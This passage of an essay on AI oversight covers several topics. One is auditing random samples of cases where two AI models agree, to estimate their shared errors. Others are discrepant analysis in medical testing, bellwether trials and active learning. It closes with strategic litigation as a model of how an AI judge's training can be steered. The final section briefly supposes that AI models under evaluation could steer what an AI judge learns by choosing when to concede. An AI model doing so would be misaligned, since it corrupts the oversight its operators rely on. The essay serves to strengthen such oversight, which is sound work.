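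The methods for finding shared errors apply less widely than the problem does. Stronger models are likely to contradict themselves less often, so the contradiction check would catch fewer errors. The probes and the detector require access to a model's activations, which a closed model's developer has but its customers do not.

All these studies also used fixed questions or existing pieces of work. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text written by another, as happens in much real oversight. An operator who needs the figure for a particular pair of models will have to check some of the answers on which both models agree in their actual work.

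## Auditing the cases on which models agree

Contradiction checks and detectors find some shared errors, but to measure how many there are, an operator has to check answers on which the models agree. There are usually too many to check them all, so the operator can check an audit sample, a set of these cases drawn at random, and use it to estimate the rate of shared error.

The FDA recommends a design like this for evaluating medical tests when the best available method of diagnosis is impractical to use on everyone. Researchers give every patient both the new test and a comparison test. They then use the best method on all the patients whose results differ and on a random sample of those whose results match.

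### Drawing the sample

Suppose two models answer 10,000 questions and disagree on 9% of them. The judge sees the 900 contested cases but not the 9,100 on which the models agree. If both models give the same wrong answer to 3% of all the questions, 300 of the agreed answers are wrong, or 3.3% of them. The operator, who doesn't know this error rate, picks 300 agreed cases at random. An auditor who works out the right answers without relying on the models will find about ten errors.

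Ten errors in 300 is a rate of 3.3%, but another sample might have contained six errors or fifteen. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 6.0%, and an interval calculated this way would include the true rate in at least 95% of such samples. The 9,100 therefore probably include between 150 and 550 wrong answers.

If shared error were 0.5%, there would be 50 wrong answers, and the auditor would find one or two. The earlier example of the updated models used these same two rates, and the judge's record there was the same whether both models had improved or neither had. An audit of 300 cases can usually distinguish the two rates. If the operator concludes that shared error is high when the auditor finds five or more errors, and low otherwise, the operator will be wrong about 3% of the time, whichever rate is true.

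The auditor may also find no errors. If a share r of the agreed answers is wrong, the chance that 300 random draws miss every error is about (1 − r)^300. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows for about 90 wrong answers. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives roughly the same limit on the error rate.

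| Agreed cases checked | Errors found if 3.3% are wrong | 95% interval | Upper limit if the auditor finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 10 | 1.6% to 6.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 2.3% to 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 2.7% to 4.0% | 0.1% |

The precision of an audit depends almost entirely on how many cases the auditor checks, rather than on the total number of cases. Checking 300 would be nearly as informative about 910,000 agreed cases as about 9,100, so an audit adds proportionally less work to a large scheme than to a small one. In the FDA's example, both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients they agreed on. A random sample of 30 of those patients would include one of the seven on average, and about a third of the time it would include none. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), an earlier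 draft of the same advice, warns that the necessary sample may be so large that it is simpler to test everyone with the best method.

### Weighting the results

The operator now needs to combine two sets of checked cases. Suppose the models' error rates are 10% and 5%, as before, and the auditor has also checked all 900 contested cases and found the better model wrong on 200. The operator could estimate that model's error rate in three ways, but only the last is right.

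| Method | Calculation | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that all agreed answers are right | 200/10,000 | 2.0% |
| Pool all the checked cases | (200 + 10)/(900 + 300) | 17.5% |
| Weight the agreed cases | (200 + 10 × 30.3)/10,000 | 5.0% |

Pooling fails because contested cases make up three quarters of the checked cases but only 9% of the questions. Each agreed case in the sample stands for 9,100/300, or 30.3, agreed cases, so each error found among them has to count 30.3 times. The same correction works for any error rate. If d is the disagreement rate, ec the error rate on contested cases and ea the error rate on agreed ones, the overall rate is:

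d × ec + (1 − d) × ea

For example, if the judge is wrong on 20% of contested cases, the whole scheme is wrong on 4.8% of questions (9% × 20% + 91% × 3.3%).

The audit also gives an estimate of coverage. The other model exposed 200 of the better model's estimated 503 errors, or 40%. Because the number of shared errors is uncertain, the true figure could be between about 27% and 58%.

An operator who can't check all 900 contested cases can sample those too. A standard rule in survey statistics is to divide the checks in proportion to each group's size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's error rate. With 400 checks and the error rates above, about 73 should go to contested cases and 327 to agreed ones. Agreed answers are much less likely to be wrong, but there are ten times as many of them, so uncertainty about them matters more to the total.

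### Cost and rare errors

An audit estimates how many errors the models share but removes very few of them. If the operator corrects the ten that the auditor found, about 290 remain unidentified. An audit is therefore worthwhile only if the estimate could change what the operator does, such as replacing one of the models or no longer relying on agreement for some kinds of question.

The estimate also goes out of date, because it can change with an update to either model or a change in the questions. When the FDA quadruples the number of healthy people in its example and leaves both tests as they were, agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, and the share of people for whom both tests are wrong falls from 3.2% to 1.4%. An operator who audits an easy month's work and applies the result to a hard month could be wrong by as much.

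Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious errors. Suppose nine of the 9,100 agreed answers are dangerous. A random audit of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would have to check about 2,600 to raise that to 95%. It is better to check a larger share of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and all of them if there are few enough.

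The operator can also sample more heavily from cases that a detector ranks as suspicious. Suppose the top tenth of the ranking, 910 cases, contains half of the 300 shared errors. If the auditor checks 150 of those cases and 150 of the other 8,190, the first sample will contain about 25 errors and the second about three. Pooling the samples without weights would give an error rate of about 9% among agreed answers. Weighting cases in the first sample by 910/150 and those in the second by 8,190/150 gives an estimate of about 3.5%, close to the true 3.3%.

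This estimate is about as precise as one from 300 cases drawn from the whole group, and the auditor finds nearly three times as many errors to correct or study. But the operator still needs to sample the lower nine tenths of the ranking at random, because they contain the other half of the errors and the operator can't otherwise estimate how many the detector misses.

### An auditor who makes the same mistake

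All these intervals account only for chance in which cases were sampled. If the auditor shares a false belief with both models, the audit will miss the error no matter how many cases it covers. The FDA likewise says that adding patients to its studies does not reduce bias.

Let h be the share of real errors that the auditor catches, and f the share of right answers that the auditor wrongly rejects. The auditor will then report an error rate of:

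q = h × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose 3.3% of agreed answers are wrong, so a sample of 300 contains about ten errors. An auditor who catches 60% of errors and never rejects a right answer will find six and report an error rate of 2%. An auditor who shares all of the models' mistakes will find none, and the operator will wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. False alarms can distort the estimate even more, because nearly all the answers are right. An auditor who catches every error but also rejects 5% of right answers will reject about 24 of the 300 and report 8%.

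An operator who knows h and f can solve the formula for r, which gives r = (q − f)/(h − f). One way to estimate h and f is to mix in questions whose answers are already known, including some with a wrong answer of the kind the models might give. But the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, and nobody knows exactly what the real ones look like.

The auditor therefore needs a standard that is unlikely to fail in the same way as the models. The auditor may be able to run a program on new inputs, or wait for the outcome of a forecast. The FDA likewise accepts following patients over time as part of a standard. If no standard exists, it suggests that a panel of experts construct one, independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects samples. If that is also impossible, the FDA advises researchers to report how often the tests agree, without presenting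 this as accuracy.

A human expert's answer is a weaker standard if the expert sees the models' answer first. The physicians who reviewed malpractice claims knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced them. An auditor should answer each question before seeing the models' answer, and should not know whether the models agreed. Mixing contested and agreed cases is an easy way to hide this. The auditor should also not use either model or a closely related one.

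### What discrepant analysis got wrong

Medical researchers learned the effects of not auditing agreed cases when they evaluated new DNA tests for infections such as chlamydia. The older method, growing the organism in a culture, missed many infections, so researchers who treated its results as the truth counted some of the new tests' correct detections as false alarms. To avoid this, they used a third test to settle the disagreements, a method called discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis.

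Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, pointed out that the resulting estimates of accuracy are too high even if the third test is perfect, because infections that both tests miss never enter the calculation.

Suppose 100 people in a study are infected. Each of the two tests detects 80 of the infections and gives no false alarms, and a perfect third test settles their disagreements. The table compares the results when the two tests' errors are independent and when they mostly overlap.

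| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests detect the infection | 64 | 75 |
| Only the new test detects it | 16 | 5 |
| Only the old test detects it | 16 | 5 |
| Neither test detects it | 4 | 15 |
| Infections the researchers know about | 96 | 85 |
| Apparent detection rate of the new test | 83% | 94% |
| True detection rate | 80% | 80% |

Discrepant analysis makes a new test look better when the new test shares more of the old test's errors, even though it is no more accurate. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that this bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the tests' accuracy.

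The third test does fix one problem by confirming the 5 or 16 infections in the table that only the new test detected. Some researchers therefore argued that discrepant analysis estimated false alarms with less bias than culture alone. Hadgu disagreed in *Discrepant analysis* (1999), citing a published example in which the method substantially overestimated accuracy. Hadgu also objected on principle that a test under evaluation should have no part in determining the truth, whereas in discrepant analysis the new test's results affect which patients get the third test, and so which patients count as infected.

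Discrepant resolution has remained in use despite the criticism. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis*, a 2022 study from Chinese hospitals, reports that the new test detected 100% of chlamydia infections in urine after discrepant resolution. The new test and the comparison test had disagreed on 11 urine samples, and DNA sequencing supported the new test on only three of them. The 100% figure means that sequencing found no infection that the new test alone had missed, but any infection that both tests missed would not have lowered it.

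*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) handles the problem better. Its third test agreed with the new system on 55 of the 86 samples on which the two systems disagreed, and with the older system on the other 31. The study reports these counts but does not change the original results, partly because nobody ran the third test on the samples on which the two systems agreed.

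People who maintain AI benchmarks can make the same mistake. If they recheck the answer key only where a new model disagrees with it, each correction in the model's favour raises its score, but the model keeps its credit wherever it and the key give the same wrong answer. They could estimate how often this happens by also rechecking a random sample of the answers that match.

### Test cases in mass litigation

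Courts use something like an audit sample when thousands of people sue over the same product. In the United States, a panel of judges can send all the federal lawsuits to one court for the stages before trial, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. That court often holds bellwether trials for a few of them. The verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs, but both sides use them to estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

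Some judges draw the test cases at random, but most let the parties influence the choice. *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)* (Song 2025) reports that even in litigation with more than 10,000 claims, judges routinely ask for the parties' views after a first stage of random sampling. Each side then has an incentive to pick the cases that suit it best. A federal appeals court observed in 1997 that this produces trials of the best and worst cases.

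The legal scholar Edward Cheng has defended the practice, arguing that the extremes can be informative. If claims are spread evenly between $0 and $200,000, the average of the best and worst claims is $100,000, the same as the average of all the claims. Song replies that real claims are not spread evenly. Many are worth nothing because the plaintiff would lose, and a few are worth a great deal.

Suppose that of 100 claims, 60 are worth nothing, 30 are worth $100,000 each and ten are worth $1 million each. The average is $130,000. If the plaintiffs' lawyers pick a million-dollar claim and the defendant picks a worthless one, the two verdicts average $500,000, nearly four times the average for all 100 claims.

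Random selection removes this bias, but it needs more trials than courts usually hold. Six claims drawn at random from these 100 would include none of the million-dollar ones more than half the time, and their average would then be too low. When enough is known about the claims, Song recommends dividing them into groups and drawing at random from each. Holian, Rothman and Toniatti (2015), in *A Modified Approach to Random Selection*, propose a compromise in which the court draws several random samples and each side can veto some of them, which makes an extreme sample less likely to be used.

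There is little direct evidence on how the two methods compare, because the remaining claims rarely go to trial. Song cites a study of two drug cases, which found that the plaintiffs chosen by the lead lawyers differed from the wider group, for example in having fewer other health problems. The study shows that the lawyers' choices were unrepresentative, but not how far the verdicts differed from those a random sample would have produced.

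Parties can also misjudge which cases are strong. In the litigation over General Motors' faulty ignition switches, there were about 3,000 plaintiffs, and the court scheduled six test trials. According to Song, the plaintiffs' lawyers had selected the first two. One collapsed because the plaintiff had committed perjury, and the other failed for lack of proof that the switch had caused the injury. Neither failure revealed much about the other plaintiffs' claims, but the lead lawyer settled most of those claims on the basis of these results, and the court overruled plaintiffs who objected.

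A developer who chooses which agreed cases an outside auditor may see has the same incentive as these lawyers, so the auditor or the operator should draw the cases instead. Checking 300 answers costs far less than holding 300 trials, which gives AI operators an advantage over courts.

### Arguing the side that both parties abandoned

Bellwether trials test claims that are still in dispute, but sometimes the two parties to a case agree on the result they want, and a court has to decide whether to accept it. The judges in thirteenth-century England who sent settled prosecutions to a jury faced a version of this problem. The US Supreme Court deals with it by appointing an outside lawyer to argue the side that nobody else will defend.

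It did so in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). An Oklahoma court had sentenced Richard Glossip to death for arranging a murder, largely on the testimony of Justin Sneed, who received a life sentence in a deal with prosecutors. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court orders new trial for death row inmate in Oklahoma* (2025) reports that two independent investigations found that misconduct by prosecutors had tainted Glossip's trials. Oklahoma's attorney general, who supports the death penalty, then formally admitted that the conviction was unsound, which is called a confession of error, and asked for a new trial.

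Both sides now wanted the same outcome, but Oklahoma's highest criminal court refused to grant it. The Federal Docket's *Glossip v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, February 2025)* (2025) quotes the court's view that the state's concession was "not based in law or fact". When Glossip and the attorney general both appealed to the Supreme Court, no party was left to defend that decision, so the justices appointed Christopher Michel, a Washington lawyer, to do it. SCOTUSblog notes that they also told all the lawyers to address whether the Supreme Court had the power to review the case. Glossip and the attorney general had little reason to press that question, since both wanted a review.

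The Court ruled against Michel, finding 5–3 that prosecutors had knowingly let Sneed give false testimony, and ordered a new trial. A confession of error carries weight but does not bind the Court, which examined the record for itself before agreeing. According to Buehler (2025), in *High Court Orders New Trial In Okla. Death Row Case*, the majority also found that the Oklahoma court had been wrong to give the attorney general's admission no weight.

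The AI judges in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, adopted the models' consensus almost every time. An operator could copy the Supreme Court by having a third model argue against the agreed answer in each case in the audit sample. This might help an auditor notice a mistake they would otherwise share with both models, provided the third model doesn't make it too.

However, the third model would be arguing against a right answer in about 290 of the 300 cases. Suppose its arguments raise the share of real errors that the auditor catches from 60% to 90%, but also lead the auditor to reject 5% of right answers. The auditor would then report about nine real errors and 14 or 15 false ones. The estimated error rate would rise from 2% to nearly 8%, further from the true rate of 3.3%. The auditor should therefore treat each objection as a reason to recheck the answer, and count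 an error only if the independent standard confirms it.

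## Training a judge on the cases it has decided

A judge's decisions can shape later ones, because courts follow precedents, the earlier decisions of other courts, and an operator can train an AI judge on past verdicts. Both courts and AI judges then learn only from cases that reached a judge, so the selection effect can change the rules they later apply.

### What close calls teach

Close calls are useful to a learner because they show where the boundary lies. Suppose a learner has to use a court's rulings to find its decision standard, a point between 0 and 100. A ruling on a case at 95 adds little, because the learner could have guessed it. If each new case lies in the middle of the range where the standard could still be, each ruling halves that range, and ten rulings narrow it to a width of about 0.1. With cases drawn at random, the same narrowing would take about 2,000 rulings.

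In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), Cohn, Atlas and Ladner studied programs that choose their own examples in this way. Their program receives many examples without answers and requests answers only for those it predicts will be informative. They report that such a program can provably learn more from the same number of answers than one that doesn't choose its examples.

Later methods use disagreement to decide which answers to request. In the basic procedure, as *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it, the learner starts with a set of candidate rules and drops any that conflict with a ruling. If V is the set of rules that remain, the region of disagreement is:

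DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in V}

The learner requests rulings only on cases in this region. Suppose drivers are liable for an accident if they were going faster than 30 miles per hour, but the learner knows only that the limit is 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40. A driver who was doing 50 is liable under all five candidates, so the learner skips that case. The candidates give different results for a driver who was doing 32, so the learner requests a ruling. The court finds him liable, which rules out 35 and 40. It then clears a driver who was doing 27, which rules out 20 and 25 and leaves only 30.

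Skipping the agreed cases loses nothing here because the correct rule is among the candidates. No ruling can eliminate it, so when all the remaining candidates agree, they agree with the correct rule. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) shows that if the correct rule is among the candidates and the good candidates disagree about few cases, the number of rulings needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of cases.

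Co-testing, from *Selective sampling with redundant views*, is the closest method to a disagreement filter. It trains two classifiers on different information about the same items, then requests the answer to a random item on which they disagree.

All this assumes the rulings are reliable. If a judge is right on only 60% of close calls, a learner would need about 65 independent rulings on nearly identical cases for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A learner may gain very little from some close calls. Lera and colleagues found that further filings did not make the outcome of hard lawsuits any clearer.

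### When every candidate makes the same mistake

Now suppose the limit is 30 on most roads but 20 outside a school. The learner's candidates are limits of 25, 30 and 35, each applying everywhere. A driver hits someone outside a school at 22. She is under all three limits, so the learner requests no ruling and never finds out that she is liable.

The next driver is doing 27 outside a school. This time the candidate limits give different verdicts, the court finds him liable, and the learner drops the limits of 30 and 35. With only 25 left, verdicts can no longer differ, so the learner requests no more rulings. From then on it will wrongly blame drivers who do 27 on ordinary roads and wrongly clear those who do 22 outside a school.

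Agnostic methods do not assume that any candidate rule is always correct, so they avoid dropping a good rule because of one ruling. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) explains that they can still concentrate on disagreements because these are enough to show which of two rules is more accurate, just as the judge's record gives the difference between two models' error rates. However, agnostic methods need more rulings. According to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), the number needed includes a term proportional to the best candidate's error rate, and no method can avoid this term in the worst case.

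But these methods are guaranteed only to find a rule about as good as the best candidate. If most accidents happen on ordinary roads, the best candidate is the limit of 30, which still clears the driver who did 22 outside the school. To discover this mistake, the learner needs rulings on some cases where the candidates agree. It could request rulings on a random tenth of those cases. Some would involve drivers outside schools, and the rulings would show that every candidate is wrong and that somebody has to add a better one.

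As in an audit, the learner must also give the random cases extra weight when it compares rules. This is called importance weighting. Suppose two models disagreed on 100 of 1,000 questions, and an operator has correct answers to all 100 and to a random 90 of the other 900. The operator uses these 190 answers to compare the current judge with a new one.

| | Current judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
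| Errors on the 100 contested cases | 30 | 10 |
| Errors on the 90 agreed cases | 2 | 10 |
| Total without weights | 32 | 20 |
| Total if each agreed case counts ten times | 50 | 110 |

The new judge looks better on the contested cases, and still does when the operator adds the random ones without weighting them. Once the cases are weighted, the new judge makes more than twice as many errors as the old one. A training program that minimised the unweighted total would choose the wrong judge for the same reason.

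### Courts that stop learning

People take disputes to court when they expect to gain from it, so a court's cases aren't chosen for what they teach, as an active learner's are. In *Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law*, Hartline, Linna and colleagues (2022) ask whether a court system can learn from cases selected this way. In their model, the court decides cases by a rule that nobody knows in advance. Each person with a dispute forms a belief about the rule from past cases, then compares the expected value of going to court, less its cost, with the value of settling.

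Suppose a landlord keeps tenants' $1,000 deposits under a clause that the court would strike down. Past cases suggest that a tenant has only a 20% chance of winning. She expects to recover $200 on average from a trial that would cost her $500, so she expects to lose $300 by suing. The landlord offers $100 and she takes it. The next tenant has the same information and does the same. Because nobody sues, no ruling corrects the 20% estimate, and the landlord keeps most of every deposit.

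If somebody paid the tenant's costs, a trial would be worth $200 to her, more than the offer. She would sue and win, and later tenants would know that they could recover the full $1,000. Her lawsuit is worth far more to all the tenants together than to her, so too few people sue when they pay all the costs themselves.

Hartline and colleagues find that when the costs of going to court are out of proportion to the benefits, inaccurate outcomes persist in the cases that settle. If the system can compel or encourage people to bring their cases, it learns and the inaccuracy vanishes over time. For a disagreement filter, only compulsion would work, such as a rule that sends the judge a random sample of the cases where there is no disagreement.

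### Rules built on unusual cases

The cases that do reach a court can also mislead it. When judges explain a decision, they often set a rule for later disputes. *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) argues that having a real dispute in front of them often makes it harder to set a good rule, although lawyers have traditionally thought that it helps. People tend to treat an example in front of them as typical even when it is not, and this tendency is stronger in a judge who has to reach a fair result for two particular parties.

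One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which a powerful Alabama official sued for libel. The US Supreme Court had almost no experience with libel law, and it saw a need to protect the civil rights movement from ruinous damages. It made libel suits by public officials very hard to win, with a rule that no other country adopted in the next forty years. Schauer argues that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule without those facts, though he does not claim that the rule is wrong. He also admits that his examples may be unrepresentative.

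Selection adds to the problem because a court sees a rule mostly in cases where it works badly. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 9,900 of 10,000 disputes. If people litigate all 100 failures but only 1% of the successes, the court sees 100 failures and 99 successes. Judges who took these cases as typical would think the rule fails about half the time and might replace it with a worse one.

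Bad rules, however, can survive because they discourage the lawsuits that would expose them. Suppose a court sets the decision standard at 60 when it should be 40. A dispute at 50 now clearly favors the defendant, so it settles, even though the plaintiff should win. The court mainly sees disputes close to 60. It may use these to lower the standard gradually, but Schauer points out that each correction also comes from a single case and can introduce a new mistake.

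*Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, by Depoorter and Rubin, reviews a more hopeful theory, in which judge-made law tends towards efficient rules, and later work on the obstacles to such improvement. In one version of the theory, inefficient rules cause more litigation, which gives courts more chances to replace them. In the example, this would require plaintiffs at 50 to keep suing even though the precedent is against them. *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, accepts much of the argument about distortion but suggests that the argument may overstate the common law's faults.

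Schauer recommends that courts decide early cases narrowly and wait for several examples before announcing a general rule. Bodies that can survey many cases may be better at writing such rules, though legislatures also react to striking events. A program trained on thousands of verdicts is less likely to give one vivid case too much weight. But if those verdicts all come from contested cases, adding more of them will not make the record representative.

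### Litigants who play for the rule

The landlord in the earlier example has a reason to keep the clause out of court. If there are 200 tenants, a ruling against it would cost the landlord $200,000. When one tenant sues, the landlord would do better to pay her $5,000 than to lose, and she would do better to accept, since she will never bring another case like it.

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, calls such a landlord a repeat player and the tenant a one-shotter. Insurance companies and prosecutors are typical repeat players, while accident victims and divorcing spouses are typical one-shotters. A repeat player can afford to lose money on one case to get a better rule for the rest. It therefore settles cases in which it expects an unfavourable rule and fights those likely to produce a favourable one. Galanter argues that unequal stakes affect which precedents exist as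 well as who wins at trial.

Galanter offers this as conjecture and mentions several limits. Parties seldom disagree about the rule itself. An insurer's staff may take a large claim to trial because a large settlement would endanger their careers, even if settling would be better for the company. Where lawyers share information about settlements, as they reportedly do in car accident cases, a settlement can influence later claims much as a precedent would.

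The evidence Galanter cites on the US government is mixed. The government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could take to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Yet it won about 70% of its appeals, hardly more than the two thirds that appellants won overall. Its restraint may have influenced which rules the Court considered, but these figures don't show whether it did. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of research confirms the relative success of repeat players, but they could win more often simply because they have better lawyers, without any effect on precedent.

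### How correct rulings can teach a wrong rule

Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, prove that a litigant can steer the rule learned from a court's decisions by choosing which cases the court hears, even if it decides every one of them correctly. In their model, a high court follows its own fixed rule, and lower courts learn from its decisions. In the simplest version, lower courts decide each new case the same way as the most similar precedent. A strategic litigator knows how both courts work and chooses which cases to bring to the high court.

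Suppose facts again lie between 0 and 100, and the high court finds for the plaintiff above 50. In the two precedents, the defendant won at 20 and the plaintiff won at 80. The lower courts therefore switch from the defendant to the plaintiff at the midpoint, 50, the same point as the high court's. The litigator favours defendants and wants the switch to come at 64.

| New rulings by the high court | Lower courts switch at | Cases they get wrong |
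|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | None |
| Defendant wins at 48 | 64 | 50 to 64 |
| Defendant wins at 48, plaintiff wins at 52 | 50 | None |

The ruling at 48 is correct, but the nearest precedent on the other side is at 80, so the midpoint moves to 64. If cases are evenly spread, the lower courts now get 14% of them wrong. A case even closer to 50 would move the midpoint almost to 65, but no further. One ruling at 52 would bring it back to 50. Close cases locate the boundary well when they come from both sides of it, but they can move the midpoint far from the boundary when they come from only one.

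The litigator can even gain by losing. Suppose there are no precedents and the lower courts find for every plaintiff by default. The litigator wants plaintiffs to win below 10 and defendants to win everywhere else, while the high court's rule is the opposite. The litigator supports the plaintiff in a case at 5 and loses. The only precedent is now a victory for a defendant, so the lower courts find for every defendant, which is what the litigator wants in 90% of cases, up from 10% before. A repeat player who settled every case it expected to lose would have missed this gain.

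Choosing the most helpful case at each step can lead to a worse outcome, because a precedent that helps now may block a better result later. Dutz and colleagues therefore give an efficient procedure for choosing the best set of available disputes. They also study cases with several relevant facts, where the lower courts draw a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest precedents on each side. If the litigator's preferred boundary crosses the high court's, and the two rules point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, two well-chosen cases are enough to teach the lower courts the litigator's rule exactly. This works only if no precedent lies where the two rules disagree or on the preferred boundary.

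The litigator in this model has the unusual advantages of fully knowing the high court's rule and how the lower courts learn, and of facing no opponent who brings other cases. Dutz and colleagues caution that we may learn nothing about American courts from such a simple model. An AI judge trained on past verdicts is more like the model's lower courts than real courts are, because it does learn by a fixed procedure. Anyone who influences which questions reach it can therefore influence what it learns, even if all its training verdicts are correct. That could include the AI models it judges, if they can choose when to concede.

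Cases drawn at random make such steering harder. In the example, a single ruling between 50 and 64 would prevent the litigator from reaching the goal, and 20 random cases have a 95% chance of including one. With those 20 cases, the nearest plaintiff's victory would lie about 5 points above the standard on average, so the litigator could move the boundary by only 2 or 3 points, compared with almost 15 without them.
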